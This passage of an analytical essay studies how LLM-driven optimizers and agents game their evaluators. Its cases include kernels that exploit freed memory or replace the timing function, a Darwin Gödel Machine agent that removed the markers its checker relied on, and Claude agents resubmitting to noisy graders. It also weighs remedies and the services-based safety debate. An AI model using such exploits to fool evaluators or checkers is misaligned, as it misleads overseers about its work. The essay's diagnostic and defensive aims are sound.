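The memory exploit is probably one of four common patterns described in the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark. The evaluator checks a kernel by comparing its answer with that of a reference program. If the reference program finishes first and frees the memory that holds its answer, the candidate may be given the same memory for its own answer. A candidate that does nothing then passes in almost no time, because the correct answer is still there.

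Lange and colleagues report giving the models the PyTorch code for the task, summaries of error messages, up to five earlier kernels that had passed, and measurements of how those kernels ran. They also supplied general tips and, in the last stage, kernels from related tasks. They don't list the evaluator's source code, and KernelBench was so new that the models probably hadn't seen its code in training. The error summaries are the most likely leak, since a message about a wrong answer can reveal something about how the evaluator compares answers.

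To exploit the evaluator deliberately, a model that couldn't see how it handled memory would have had to guess that a kernel that did nothing might pass. A blind proposal needs only a bug that stops the kernel from writing its output, and broken kernels were common. In a later version of the system, only 55 to 70 percent of proposals for the forward calculations were valid before the company added a filter. Nobody has reported how many of the broken kernels wrote nothing. But the original project collected more than 17,000 kernels that had passed its checks, so if even one proposal in a thousand wrote nothing, the search would have produced at least 17 such kernels.

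The search would then have spread the exploit. It showed the models earlier kernels in order from slowest to fastest, so an empty kernel would have appeared last, as the best example. Stage four could also have carried the exploit to other tasks.

The first empty kernel was therefore probably blind (about 75 percent confidence). The company's statement that "the system" found the exploit fits either explanation, since the system includes both the models and the search. The verdict would change if the prompt behind that kernel turned out to describe how the evaluator used memory.

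An engineer could check this by replaying the prompts that produced the earliest empty kernels, adding to half of them a note that the evaluator fills the output memory with random numbers before each test. If the empty kernels were bugs, they would appear at the same rate with or without the note. The published archive alone isn't enough to calculate that rate, which also requires the kernels that failed.

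### What stricter kernel tests found

Seven months later, the company published a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting states. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) first ran an updated optimizer on 200 of the original KernelBench tasks. Its average speedup was 3.13 times, but fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks they considered compromised.

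Not all of that difference is gaming. Of the 88 excluded tasks, more than 70 were excluded at least partly because the original PyTorch code was inefficient. One excluded kernel correctly multiplied a diagonal matrix by another matrix, and it ran 51 times as fast as the original because the original wasted time multiplying by zeros.

Another excluded task ended with a softmax, an operation that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The list had only one number, so the answer was always 1. The winning kernel used 1, with a comment explaining why, and ran 124 times as fast. Its code still contained the long calculation that came before the softmax, but never used the result.

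This shortcut was almost certainly targeted, because it depended on a redundancy that the model could see in the PyTorch code and that the comment mentions. It is less clear whether it was an exploit, because it gives the right answer for every input and a human engineer might well have done the same. It defeats the task's purpose only if that purpose was to test how well a model writes a kernel for the full calculation. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab fixed tasks of this kind in its update, but kept some other redundant operations because they occur in real programs.

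The new benchmark also revealed sample overfitting. Some kernels for simpler operations lost their advantage on input sizes that the search hadn't used, while kernels for a more complex image-recognition block kept theirs. In some runs, the prompt included the input sizes, which could improve the measured speed. Comparing kernels from those runs with the others on new sizes would help show how much of the overfitting was targeted.

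The other three patterns in KernelBench v0.1 are calling an existing library instead of writing a kernel, writing a kernel but never using it, and doing the work where the timer doesn't measure it. The update recommends comparing every result with the limits of the hardware. On an H100 chip, for example, multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in a common 16-bit format takes at least 0.138 milliseconds, so any faster result is an error or an exploit. This check catches empty kernels even when no one knows how they arose.

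*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) gives rates for newer agents. Its checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 percent of the total. The last column of the table is a judgement of how easily each of the four most common exploits could arise by accident.

| Exploit | Share of submissions | Plausible as a blind proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating at lower precision than the task required | 6.4% | Yes, it is a common way to speed up code |
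| Replacing the function that measures time | 3.3% | Hardly ever |
| Moving work to a queue that the timer doesn't record | 2.5% | Sometimes, since programmers use such queues for other reasons |
| Saving correct answers during the check and replaying them when timed | 1.6% | Sometimes, since saving results is a common technique |

A single gaming rate for kernel writers would therefore combine exploits with very different origins. Replacing the timer does nothing useful in a kernel except change its score, so even one example is strong evidence of targeting.

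*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes an exploit that contrasts with the empty kernels. The task was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The problem definition showed that all the test inputs were positive. GPT-5.5 wrote code that returned such inputs unchanged, with a working kernel as a fallback for other cases, and got a 374x speedup.

On an H100, reading and writing that much data would take about 3.8 milliseconds, and the standard version takes about 7, so no correct kernel could be twice as fast. The paper calls the exploit deliberate, partly because of the fallback. The fallback alone is weak evidence, since programmers often write a fast path for one case and a general path for the rest. But this fast path would be wrong for any negative number, which a model is very unlikely to overlook when the task is to handle negative numbers. Targeting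 seems about 95 percent likely. Adding negative numbers to the problem definition and checking whether the shortcut disappeared would settle the question.

### The markers that the Darwin Gödel Machine removed

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a loop in which coding agents rewrite their own code, and an archive keeps the versions that can still edit programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the changes. When its context became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text, without running the tool. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run of 150 iterations meant to fix this.

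The checker relied on markers that the agent's code added to its log whenever a tool really ran. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn one point per task for avoiding this, and up to one more for using tools in every call. The score was the average over three programming tasks.

One agent, node 114, reached the perfect score of 2.0 through an edit that removed the markers and recorded tool use in a different format. The model could still invent results, but the checker could no longer detect them. Another agent, node 96, scored 1.67 with legitimate changes, such as deleting invented results from the text when no tool had run.

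According to the paper's appendix, Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agent while it edited its code and instructed it not to change the markers. Sakana AI, which worked on the project, calls the instruction explicit in its summary, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*. The agent may have inferred from the instruction that the markers mattered for the score. It could also read logs from its earlier evaluations.

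The broken instruction makes targeting the natural first explanation. A second reason to suspect targeting is that Zhang and colleagues found such gaming more often when the checker was visible. They give no counts, but the increase suggests that some agents used what they could read. The comparison can't be used to classify node 114, though, because its checker was hidden.

The edit looks like an ordinary attempt to tidy up the log. Its comments describe a change from text markers to a structured format and don't mention detection. Better logging was also a sensible way to approach the task, and the honest changes leading to node 96 began with it. A model reorganizing the log could have dropped the markers because it lost track of an instruction. Breaking the instruction shows that the model was unreliable, but not whether it was careless or aiming at the checker.

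Zhang and colleagues note that node 114 got its perfect score after only two changes from the starting agent. That doesn't rule out luck, because the loop had already made many other agents, over a hundred if the nodes are numbered in order of creation. An accident with a 1 percent chance per attempt would have about a 68 percent chance of happening at least once in 114 attempts.

Targeting is only slightly more likely than an accident here, with a probability of perhaps 60 percent. The search had little to do with how the exploit arose. It mostly brought node 114 to the researchers' attention by giving it the highest score.

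The log may already contain better evidence. In this loop, an agent reads its evaluation results, writes a proposal for the next change, and then carries it out. The appendix shows the edit behind node 114 but not the proposal. Targeting would be nearly certain if the agent wrote in the proposal that the markers were lowering the score, but an accident would become more likely if it proposed only a cleaner log.

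A new experiment could keep the markers and the instruction but use a checker that detects invented results another way, such as by comparing them with a separate record of which tools ran. The evaluation logs would have to reflect the new method so that agents could learn of the change. If agents removed the markers just as often, they wouldn't be doing it to fool the checker.

Sakana AI describes a second behaviour as reward hacking. The model wrote a fake log showing that its tests had passed, and later treated the log as real. This fits the definition of an exploit poorly. The benchmark runs its own tests on the finished code, so the fake log didn't improve the score and probably lowered it, because the model stopped looking for mistakes.

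### An agent that kept changing the seed

The fourth case has the least evidence, a short online comment by the person who ran the project in 2026. Claude Fable had to write an algorithm that redraws an image with polygons, as close to the original as possible. It could use one set of images freely and submit programs to a server, which returned their scores on a hidden validation set.

The instructions said that the true goal was to do well on a third set of images, which the model would never see, and warned against overfitting to the other two. They also required the model to make 20 submissions before finishing. The last 13 were versions of the same algorithm with different random seeds.

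If the seed affects the score only by luck, the highest-scoring of 13 equally good versions will score about 1.7 standard deviations above their average on the validation set, but its expected gain on new images is zero. This deliberately repeats the seed change from Karpathy's progress chart, and it did not advance the stated goal.

The search's share can't be cleanly separated from the model's here, because the model both wrote the programs and carried out the search. It couldn't know which seed would score well, so each choice of seed was a blind proposal. But the model may have kept trying seeds in response to the evaluator's noise. We therefore have to ask whether the strategy was targeted, separately from whether each candidate was.

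The model almost certainly chose each seed blindly, but the strategy of varying the seed clearly came from the model, since nothing in the outer loop told it to do so. It's harder to say why it did. It may have been trying to exploit chance variation in the scores. Or it may have had no other changes left to try after seven submissions and used new seeds to fill the quota of 20. In that case, the instructions caused the behaviour, and a less noisy evaluator wouldn't have changed it.

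Similar runs elsewhere favour the first explanation, because the agents in them had identified the weakness they were using. A research team had groups of four to six Claude agents submit results to a shared leaderboard. One agent judged the hidden metric to be mostly noise, then made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row. In another task, a language model graded an essay. The agents worked out that its grades varied by chance and kept resubmitting the same text in the hope of a better grade. The team saw the same behaviour when it repeated the run with a different Claude model.

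One of the agents on the essay task restarted with an empty context and went back to gathering evidence. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it returned to chasing the score. The model's weights hadn't changed, so the changes in behavior apparently came from what was in its context.

Claude Fable's strategy was probably a response to noise in the validation score (about 65 percent confidence). The main reason for doubt is that the project required 20 submissions, so the model may have changed seeds just to fill the quota. An engineer could test this by repeating the project with and without the quota, each time using both an evaluator that scores a single seed and one that averages each program over many seeds. If the model stopped changing seeds when the scores were averaged, even with the quota in place, it had been responding to the noise. If it stopped only when the quota was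 removed, it had been filling its remaining submissions.

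## What the answer changes for systems built from AI services

A cache program that keeps every token wastes memory but does little other harm. Whether the search or the model produced an exploit matters more when a company links several AI systems and lets a search tune the whole arrangement, because the same search and the same model may then be used in many places. One influential proposal for making advanced AI safe relies on such arrangements.

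### General ability from bounded services

Writers on the dangers of very capable AI have often pictured a single agent that pursues its own goals across every kind of task. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes an alternative called comprehensive AI services. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a book or designing a machine part. It delivers a limited result using limited time and resources. Broad services call on narrower ones, and some services develop new services, as an LLM-driven optimizer does on a small scale. Together, these services could do whatever a general agent could, without an overall goal.

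Part of the safety case is that a bounded task gives a system no reason to seek power. Gathering resources or avoiding shutdown would help with almost any long-term goal, but not with translating a sentence. If developers also penalize a system for the computing it uses, optimization should remove any modelling and planning that the task doesn't need. Drexler compares the result to a race car, which can't carry a load of passengers because its designers optimized it for something else.

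The other part concerns the boundaries between services. Developers decide what information each service receives, and a service can't pass on information it never received. Developers can also set services to compete with or criticize one another, and a service that is a fixed function can't negotiate a common plan with the others. Drexler concludes that even a collection of very capable services doesn't have to act like a single agent.

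Drexler expects optimization to reduce risk if the objective is limited in space, time and scope and also penalizes unintended effects. An exploit fails the second condition, because the score doesn't penalize the harm. The van planner that leaves out the farthest addresses has a tightly bounded task, but optimization still makes the planner worse.

### If the search produces the exploit

Suppose the delivery company now runs a chain of services. One plans routes, another writes messages to customers, and a third sorts their replies into complaints and questions. An outer search rewrites all three prompts, counts the complaints each version of the chain records per thousand parcels, and keeps the version with the fewest.

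The company has vetted every service. The sorter, for instance, must file at least 95 percent of replies correctly. If a fifth of the replies are complaints, a sorter can pass that test while filing a quarter of all complaints as questions. Recorded complaints then fall by 25 percent, so the search keeps this sorter even though customers are no happier.

The argument that vetting isn't enough has four premises: the proposals are blind, the search scores the whole chain on a metric with a gap, some combination of individually acceptable services exploits that gap, and the search tries enough combinations to find it. Vetting the services one at a time doesn't affect any of these.

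With ten approved versions of each service, the company has 1,000 possible chains. If five of them game the metric, picking a chain at random would give the company a 0.5 percent chance of getting one of the five. A search that scored all 1,000 would always pick one of them if gaming lowered the complaint count more than the best honest chain did.

Two recent proofs support the premise that a system can be unacceptable even when each of its parts is acceptable. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) shows that two agents, neither of which can reach a forbidden capability alone, can reach it together if the capability requires abilities from both. For example, if one service held customers' addresses and another held their holiday dates, the two together could list the empty houses.

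*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar result by contradiction. Suppose planner A is safe with message writer D, and planner B is safe with message writer C, but A is unsafe with C. An inspector who approves services one at a time must approve all four to allow every safe pair, but this also allows A with C. The inspector can prevent that only by rejecting A or C, which also rules out a safe pair.

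These proofs show that bad combinations can exist, not that they are common. A search makes them more likely to end up in use because it selects for high scores wherever they occur. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the pattern of interaction between models is the main determinant of safety. It describes systems that met a fairness metric by abandoning their task. But the choice of model can also matter a great deal. In the original Quran study, two agents worked under the same rule for keeping changes, and only one memorized answers.

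Drexler can accept most of this. *Reframing Superintelligence* predicts that perverse interactions between services will be routine, and it treats unintended agent-like behaviour arising under evolutionary pressure as a real concern. The best defence of the proposal is that a chain of services is easier to repair than a single agent, because the company can inspect what passes between the services and no service would resist the repair. The company could, for example, compare the sorter's output with a sample that people have sorted.

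That reply is convincing for any one exploit, but the search continues after the repair and may find the next gap, as happened with Ofria's digital organisms. The company therefore has to limit the loop as well as the services, by checking the chain's final results on fresh data and capping the number of versions the loop tries.

### If the inner model produces the exploit

Now suppose the language model that rewrites the prompts can read how the company scores the chain. It writes a sorter prompt that files doubtful complaints as questions, and it would have written a different prompt if the company had counted both complaints and questions. The service that develops the other services has then modelled its evaluator and used a gap in the scoring.

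This weakens the part of the safety case that relies on optimization to remove modelling that doesn't serve the objective. A model of the evaluator does serve the objective, because it raises the score, so pressure to do well on the metric will preserve it. Penalizing compute use won't remove it either, unless the penalty for finding the exploit is larger than the gain in score.

The problem extends beyond this chain only if the company uses the same model elsewhere and the model's tendency to exploit evaluators carries over. Reuse is likely when one general-purpose model can do many jobs. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports on carry-over in small models that learned to cheat in one test environment and were then given ordinary programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark. Among the solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose for every model after fine-tuning, reaching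 41 percent for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

Training had changed the weights of those models. In AlphaEvolve or autoresearch, the inner model's weights stay fixed during a run, so an exploit there reveals a tendency the model already had. The tendency may also depend on the setup, since Codex stopped hardcoding verse ids after the researchers changed the loop.

Someone who favours the services model could also reply that gaming an evaluator is different from pursuing a long-term goal, because a model can exploit a test within one task and carry nothing over to the next. Most documented exploits fit this description. But the reply holds only if nothing persists between tasks, and in the Quran project Claude saved notes for later runs without being asked. Askarbekuly and colleagues now recommend checking an agent's memory and global settings after every run.

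A targeted exploit therefore gives reason to doubt that the model stays within its task, but it doesn't prove that the model has wider aims. The company can learn more by moving the flaw in its other uses of the model and checking whether the proposals change.

### If the exploit needs both

The planner that reports distances in miles is an example. In the invented figures used earlier, this exploit won 87 percent of runs, each with 100 proposals. Hiding the evaluator lowered that to 10 percent, and turning off selection lowered it to 2 percent.

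Either change may be enough for now, but making only one assumes that the rest of the loop stays the same. If the company hides the evaluator and later raises the budget from 100 proposals to 2,000, the exploit will win about 86 percent of runs again. If it turns off selection instead and later adopts a model that writes the exploit in 30 percent of proposals, 30 percent of its final programs will contain the exploit. The company would have to measure the rate again after each change of model or budget.

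### Whether services would stay bounded

Critics of the services model doubt that a system built from services would remain a collection of bounded parts. Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) presents the objection as a dilemma in which powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

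Ngo argues that many complex tasks don't split neatly into parts. Writing an essay about someone's ideas, for instance, depends on an overall impression that keeps changing as the writer works. An overseer also has to combine the services for each new task. It would need broad knowledge and the ability to plan far ahead, and if it had its own goals, it could use the other services to pursue them. An optimizer that tunes a whole pipeline is an early and very limited overseer, which is one reason to care whether its inner model targets evaluators.

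Drexler replies that broad knowledge is compatible with a narrow task, since a good translator has to know a lot about the world. The work of coordination also divides into bounded jobs, such as choosing services, supplying resources and monitoring quality. Ngo anticipates this answer and says the real disagreement is then over how well such a divided overseer would compete with a unified one, a question that is still open.

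Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that competition will push people towards agents. A tool AI only gives advice, and a person decides whether to act on it. If that person accounts for half the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast AI can at most double the speed, which creates pressure to remove the person. Gwern also argues that systems become more capable when they can choose their own data, computation and even design. The essay's examples include automated search over designs, so on this view an optimizer that rewrites its own pipeline is already becoming more of an agent.

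The strongest answer to the point about speed is that a person doesn't have to approve every step. Drexler separates development, which can run quickly because its products don't yet affect the world, from the decision to put a product to use. If an optimizer runs unattended for ten hours and a person then spends an hour reviewing the winner, removing the person saves only about a tenth of the total time. This answer is weaker if the reviewer can't recognize an exploit, and Gwern also expects people to check less as they come to trust a system.

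The optimizers described so far give each side some support. AlphaEvolve and autoresearch give a narrow job to a general-purpose model whose abilities extend beyond that job, as Ngo would expect. But exploits such as the missing slice needed no long-term goal, and an ordinary check can stop them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which builds on Drexler's work, suggests that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of less general agents with complementary skills. In that case, the safety of the combined system would matter even if each agent had modest abilities.

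### Matching remedies to causes

The table shows how much each remedy should help against each cause.

| Remedy | Blind proposal that the search selected | Proposal that targeted the flaw | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output checks | Stop this exploit | Stop this exploit, but the model may find another gap | Poudel and colleagues now treat outputs of the wrong length as invalid, but give no before-and-after rate |
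| Fresh held-out data | Expose lucky gains, but not missing checks | Expose memorized answers, but not missing checks | One of four changes that together ended hardcoding in the Quran study |
| Smaller search budget | Gives luck fewer chances | Helps little if the exploit appears early | On KernelBench, the excess of public over private gains was 26 points after 10 steps and 58 after 100 |
| Less information about the evaluator | Doesn't help | Makes the exploit rarer, unless scores reveal the flaw | Another of the four changes in the Quran study |
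| Narrower edit rights | Prevent some accidental deletions | Block some routes to the flaw | Cheng and colleagues saw fewer exploits, but gave no rates |
| A different model | Helps if it makes the mistake less often | Helps if it is less able or less inclined to exploit the flaw | In Vesper, reviewers flagged 8 to 17 percent of one model's candidates and none of another's |
| Review before a candidate becomes a parent | Stops the spread | Stops the spread, but the model can write the exploit again | In Vesper, no improvement in the best valid score |

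Google Cloud's precautions for AlphaEvolve users cover both causes. The one aimed most directly at targeting is to keep the scoring code in a separate file that the model can't see. The others mostly work whatever the cause. Google Cloud advises users to reject programs that call certain functions for reaching the operating system or inspecting other code, and to confirm that nothing outside the editable block has changed. Checking for such changes would have caught the slice that went missing from a locked function in the KV-cache search. Google Cloud also advises users to run each program twice on the same input and check that the outputs match, and to be suspicious of any program that finishes in microseconds, because it probably contains stored answers.

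A search may break a rule if doing so improves the score by more than the penalty reduces it. Suppose a van planner's score drops by the equivalent of $w$ kilometres for each parcel it fails to deliver. Skipping five parcels to save 60 kilometres then improves the score whenever $w$ is below 12. Google Cloud recommends raising the penalty substantially and, if the problem continues, stating in the instructions that such solutions are invalid whatever their score.

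It also recommends partial credit, on the grounds that a program that passes four of five tests is closer to correct than one that passes none. Partial credit helps the search make progress but lets incomplete programs compete with complete ones. An engineer can get most of the benefit by giving partial credit during the search and requiring the final winner to pass every test.

Fixed random seeds prevent a program from winning through a lucky rerun, but they also give the search an unchanging sample to overfit. The guidance's last step, testing the winners on held-out data after the run, is therefore nearly essential. Google Cloud gives no figures for how well any of these precautions work.

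### What review achieved in Vesper

Some figures on review come from tests of Vesper, the optimizer that bars suspected exploits from becoming parents. Its agents had to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, making the sum of the radii as large as possible. The reviewing agent used the smaller of the two models tested. Each setup had two runs of 40 million tokens, and in half of the setups the agents could consult a database of earlier attempts.

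| Model and database access | Candidates flagged | Best valid score with review | Best valid score without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, no database | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, database | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, no database | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, database | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Without review, the larger model's runs reported scores above 10 billion. No real packing can come close to that. The circles can't cover more area than the square, so $\pi\sum r_i^2 \le 1$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

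$$\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i \le \sqrt{26\sum r_i^2} \le \sqrt{\frac{26}{\pi}} \approx 2.88$$

Review kept these impossible scores out of the results, but it never led to a better valid solution. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* concludes that review helped the larger model, yet in its own results the best valid score was the same in one comparison and lower with review in the other. The differences are small and could be noise. Review also used tokens that could have gone to new candidates, and the larger model produced about a quarter fewer candidates with it.

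A rule that rejected every score above 2.88 would have removed the absurd results with almost no effort. But it would have missed a program that scored 2.7 by letting circles overlap slightly, and a reviewer is more useful for catching exploits like that. The paper doesn't separate flagged programs with plausible scores from the rest, so we can't tell how often the reviewer caught something a simple limit would have missed.

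The comparison between models suggests that the larger model contributed a lot to the exploits. The smaller model might have missed its own exploits when it acted as reviewer, but its unreviewed runs never reported an impossible score either. The agents' working folders included the evaluation code, so rerunning the larger model without access to that code would help show whether it was targeting the evaluator.

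Developers also use review when they train models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers tested each submitted patch in a separate environment so an agent couldn't carry changes from its own workspace into the tests. A judging model then read both the code and the tests for every submission that passed, and successful hacks earned no reward. Other judges looked for tasks that nobody had solved because the requirements or the grading were faulty. The judge's mistakes may matter more in training than in a search with a fixed model, because a missed exploit earns a reward and becomes more likely in later attempts.

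### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

An engineer who blames the model for an exploit that the search selected will usually hide the evaluator or change the model. Neither adds the missing check, so a long enough run will probably produce the exploit again. Hiding the evaluator also removes useful feedback, which may make the model's legitimate work worse, and the company may stop using a good model in pipelines where it caused no trouble. If the exploit returns, the engineer at least has a chance to notice the mistake.

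When the model targeted an exploit but the search gets blamed, the mistake can be harder to notice. The engineer adds the missing check and shortens the run, and the exploit disappears from that pipeline. Nobody then has a reason to look at the other pipelines where the model still runs, though it may be able to read evaluators there that have different gaps.

The engineer can weigh these costs without being sure of the cause. Let $q$ be the probability that the model targeted the flaw, $L$ the expected loss elsewhere if it did and nobody checks, $d$ the share of that loss that a check would prevent, and $c$ the cost of checking the model's other uses. The check is worthwhile when

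$$q\,d\,L > c$$

Suppose the check takes two weeks of work, the expected loss $L$ is equivalent to 40 weeks, and the check would prevent half of that loss. The check is then worthwhile if the chance of targeting is above 10 percent. That chance is right at the threshold for the missing slice in the KV-cache programs and well above it, at about 60 percent, for the markers that the Darwin Gödel Machine removed. If a company used a model in only one place, $L$ would be much smaller and the check might not be worthwhile.

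### What to do before the cause is known

Some remedies are worth using immediately because they help in either case and take little effort. The engineer can add the missing output check, compare the locked code with the original after every edit, and score the final winner on held-out data. Giving each run its own copy of the project keeps an exploit in one run from spreading to another. Review by a second model is also reasonable when a false winner would have serious consequences, but the results from Vesper suggest trying simple limits first. Reviewing only the candidates that set a new record would require fewer reviews, although an exploit that scored just below the record could then become a parent.

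Cutting the search budget or changing the model can usually wait until the engineer knows the cause. A smaller budget may miss a real improvement, and changing the model could introduce a different exploit. If the exploit could do serious harm, though, the engineer should stop the run or restrict the model's access first and look for the cause afterwards.

Making every change at once stops the exploit fastest, but it hides the cause, as in the Quran follow-up. Before changing anything, the engineer should save the model version, the evaluator, the parent programs and the exact prompt that produced the first exploit. The engineer can then apply all the fixes to the working system at once, and test them one at a time by running replays in an isolated copy of the old loop.
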